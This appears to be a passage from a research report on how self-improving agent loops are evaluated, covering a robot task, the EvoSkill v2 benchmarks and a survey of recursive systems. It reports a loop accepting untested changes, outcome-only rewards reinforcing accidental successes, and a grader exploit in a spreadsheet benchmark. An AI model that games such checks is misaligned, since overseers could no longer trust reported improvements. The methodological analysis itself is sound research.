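Suppose a robot's task has 15 steps that each work 80% of the time, and a change makes the eighth step work every time. The robot reaches that step in 21% of attempts and completes the remaining seven steps in 21% of those. Success on the whole task therefore rises only from 3.5% to 4.4%.

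The same problem makes the change hard to test. Of 20 fresh attempts, only about four would reach the eighth step. In round 60 of the real run, five of the six fresh test cases for the grasp ended before the robot tried to grasp anything. Between rounds 40 and 65, the loop accepted 22 changes that had no wins or losses in the comparisons. These changes had fixed failures the agents had already seen, and the acceptance rule treated the lack of further evidence as a pass.

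Success on the whole task can mislead too. The robot put an object in the sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but in nine of those 14 it had failed an intermediate step. Often it had dropped the object, which happened to fall in. A self-training loop that counts only the outcome would reinforce whatever the robot did before the accidental drop.

Wang recommends starting some tests just before the changed step, so that every attempt runs it, and repeating any comparison in which the old and new versions differ. The run gives some support for repeating comparisons, since 16 of the 36 that Wang repeated did not give the same result. Starting tests just before the changed step remains a proposal, and an owner who adopts it would still need full attempts to see whether the whole task improves. The study follows one long run without controls, so it is better evidence of how these failures happen than of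 how often they do.

Small test sets can make chance differences look like real ones, even when every item is relevant. One of EvoSkill v2's benchmarks simulates a bank's customer service and has only 31 held-out tasks, with three attempts at each. Huang and colleagues report that their method beat the stronger of two rival methods by 5.4 points, which is five of the 93 attempts. Two tasks on which one method passed all three attempts and the other failed all three would more than account for that difference. The largest gain over having no skills was 21.5 points, or 20 attempts, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

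Repeating attempts at the same held-out tasks reduces noise between runs, but it can't make up for having too few different tasks. On the spreadsheet benchmark, the agent attempted each task three times, and it failed all three attempts on nine in ten of the held-out tasks that it failed at least once.

In EvoSkill v2, Huang and colleagues accept the skills from every round because, with noisy scores, a keep-if-better rule may reject a good edit by chance. This avoids the winner's curse but leaves no gate against harmful edits, which remain unless the evolver detects and repairs them. A strict gate would need far more tasks, since even REUSE, with 2,000 items, could reliably detect only gains of at least a few points.

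### How often studies make these checks

Even a large and sound held-out set can't show whether the loop would succeed again. Researchers have to run the whole loop more than once to find out. Of the 90 self-described recursive systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 60% were tested on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% came with an audit of two or more full runs. In the hand-coded sample, the shares were 45% and 14%.

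Evaluating one finished system several times doesn't count as repeating the loop, because it can't show how much the result depends on luck early in the loop. The 60% figure doesn't cover graders, so some of those studies could still miss an exploit like the one in the spreadsheet benchmark.

Evidence is thinnest for the claim that a system has become better at improving itself. Twenty-six studies claimed this, and 23 reported a related comparison. Only four gave the earlier and later improvement procedures the same starting system and budget. Without that comparison, the final system may be better only because an unchanged procedure had more time to work.
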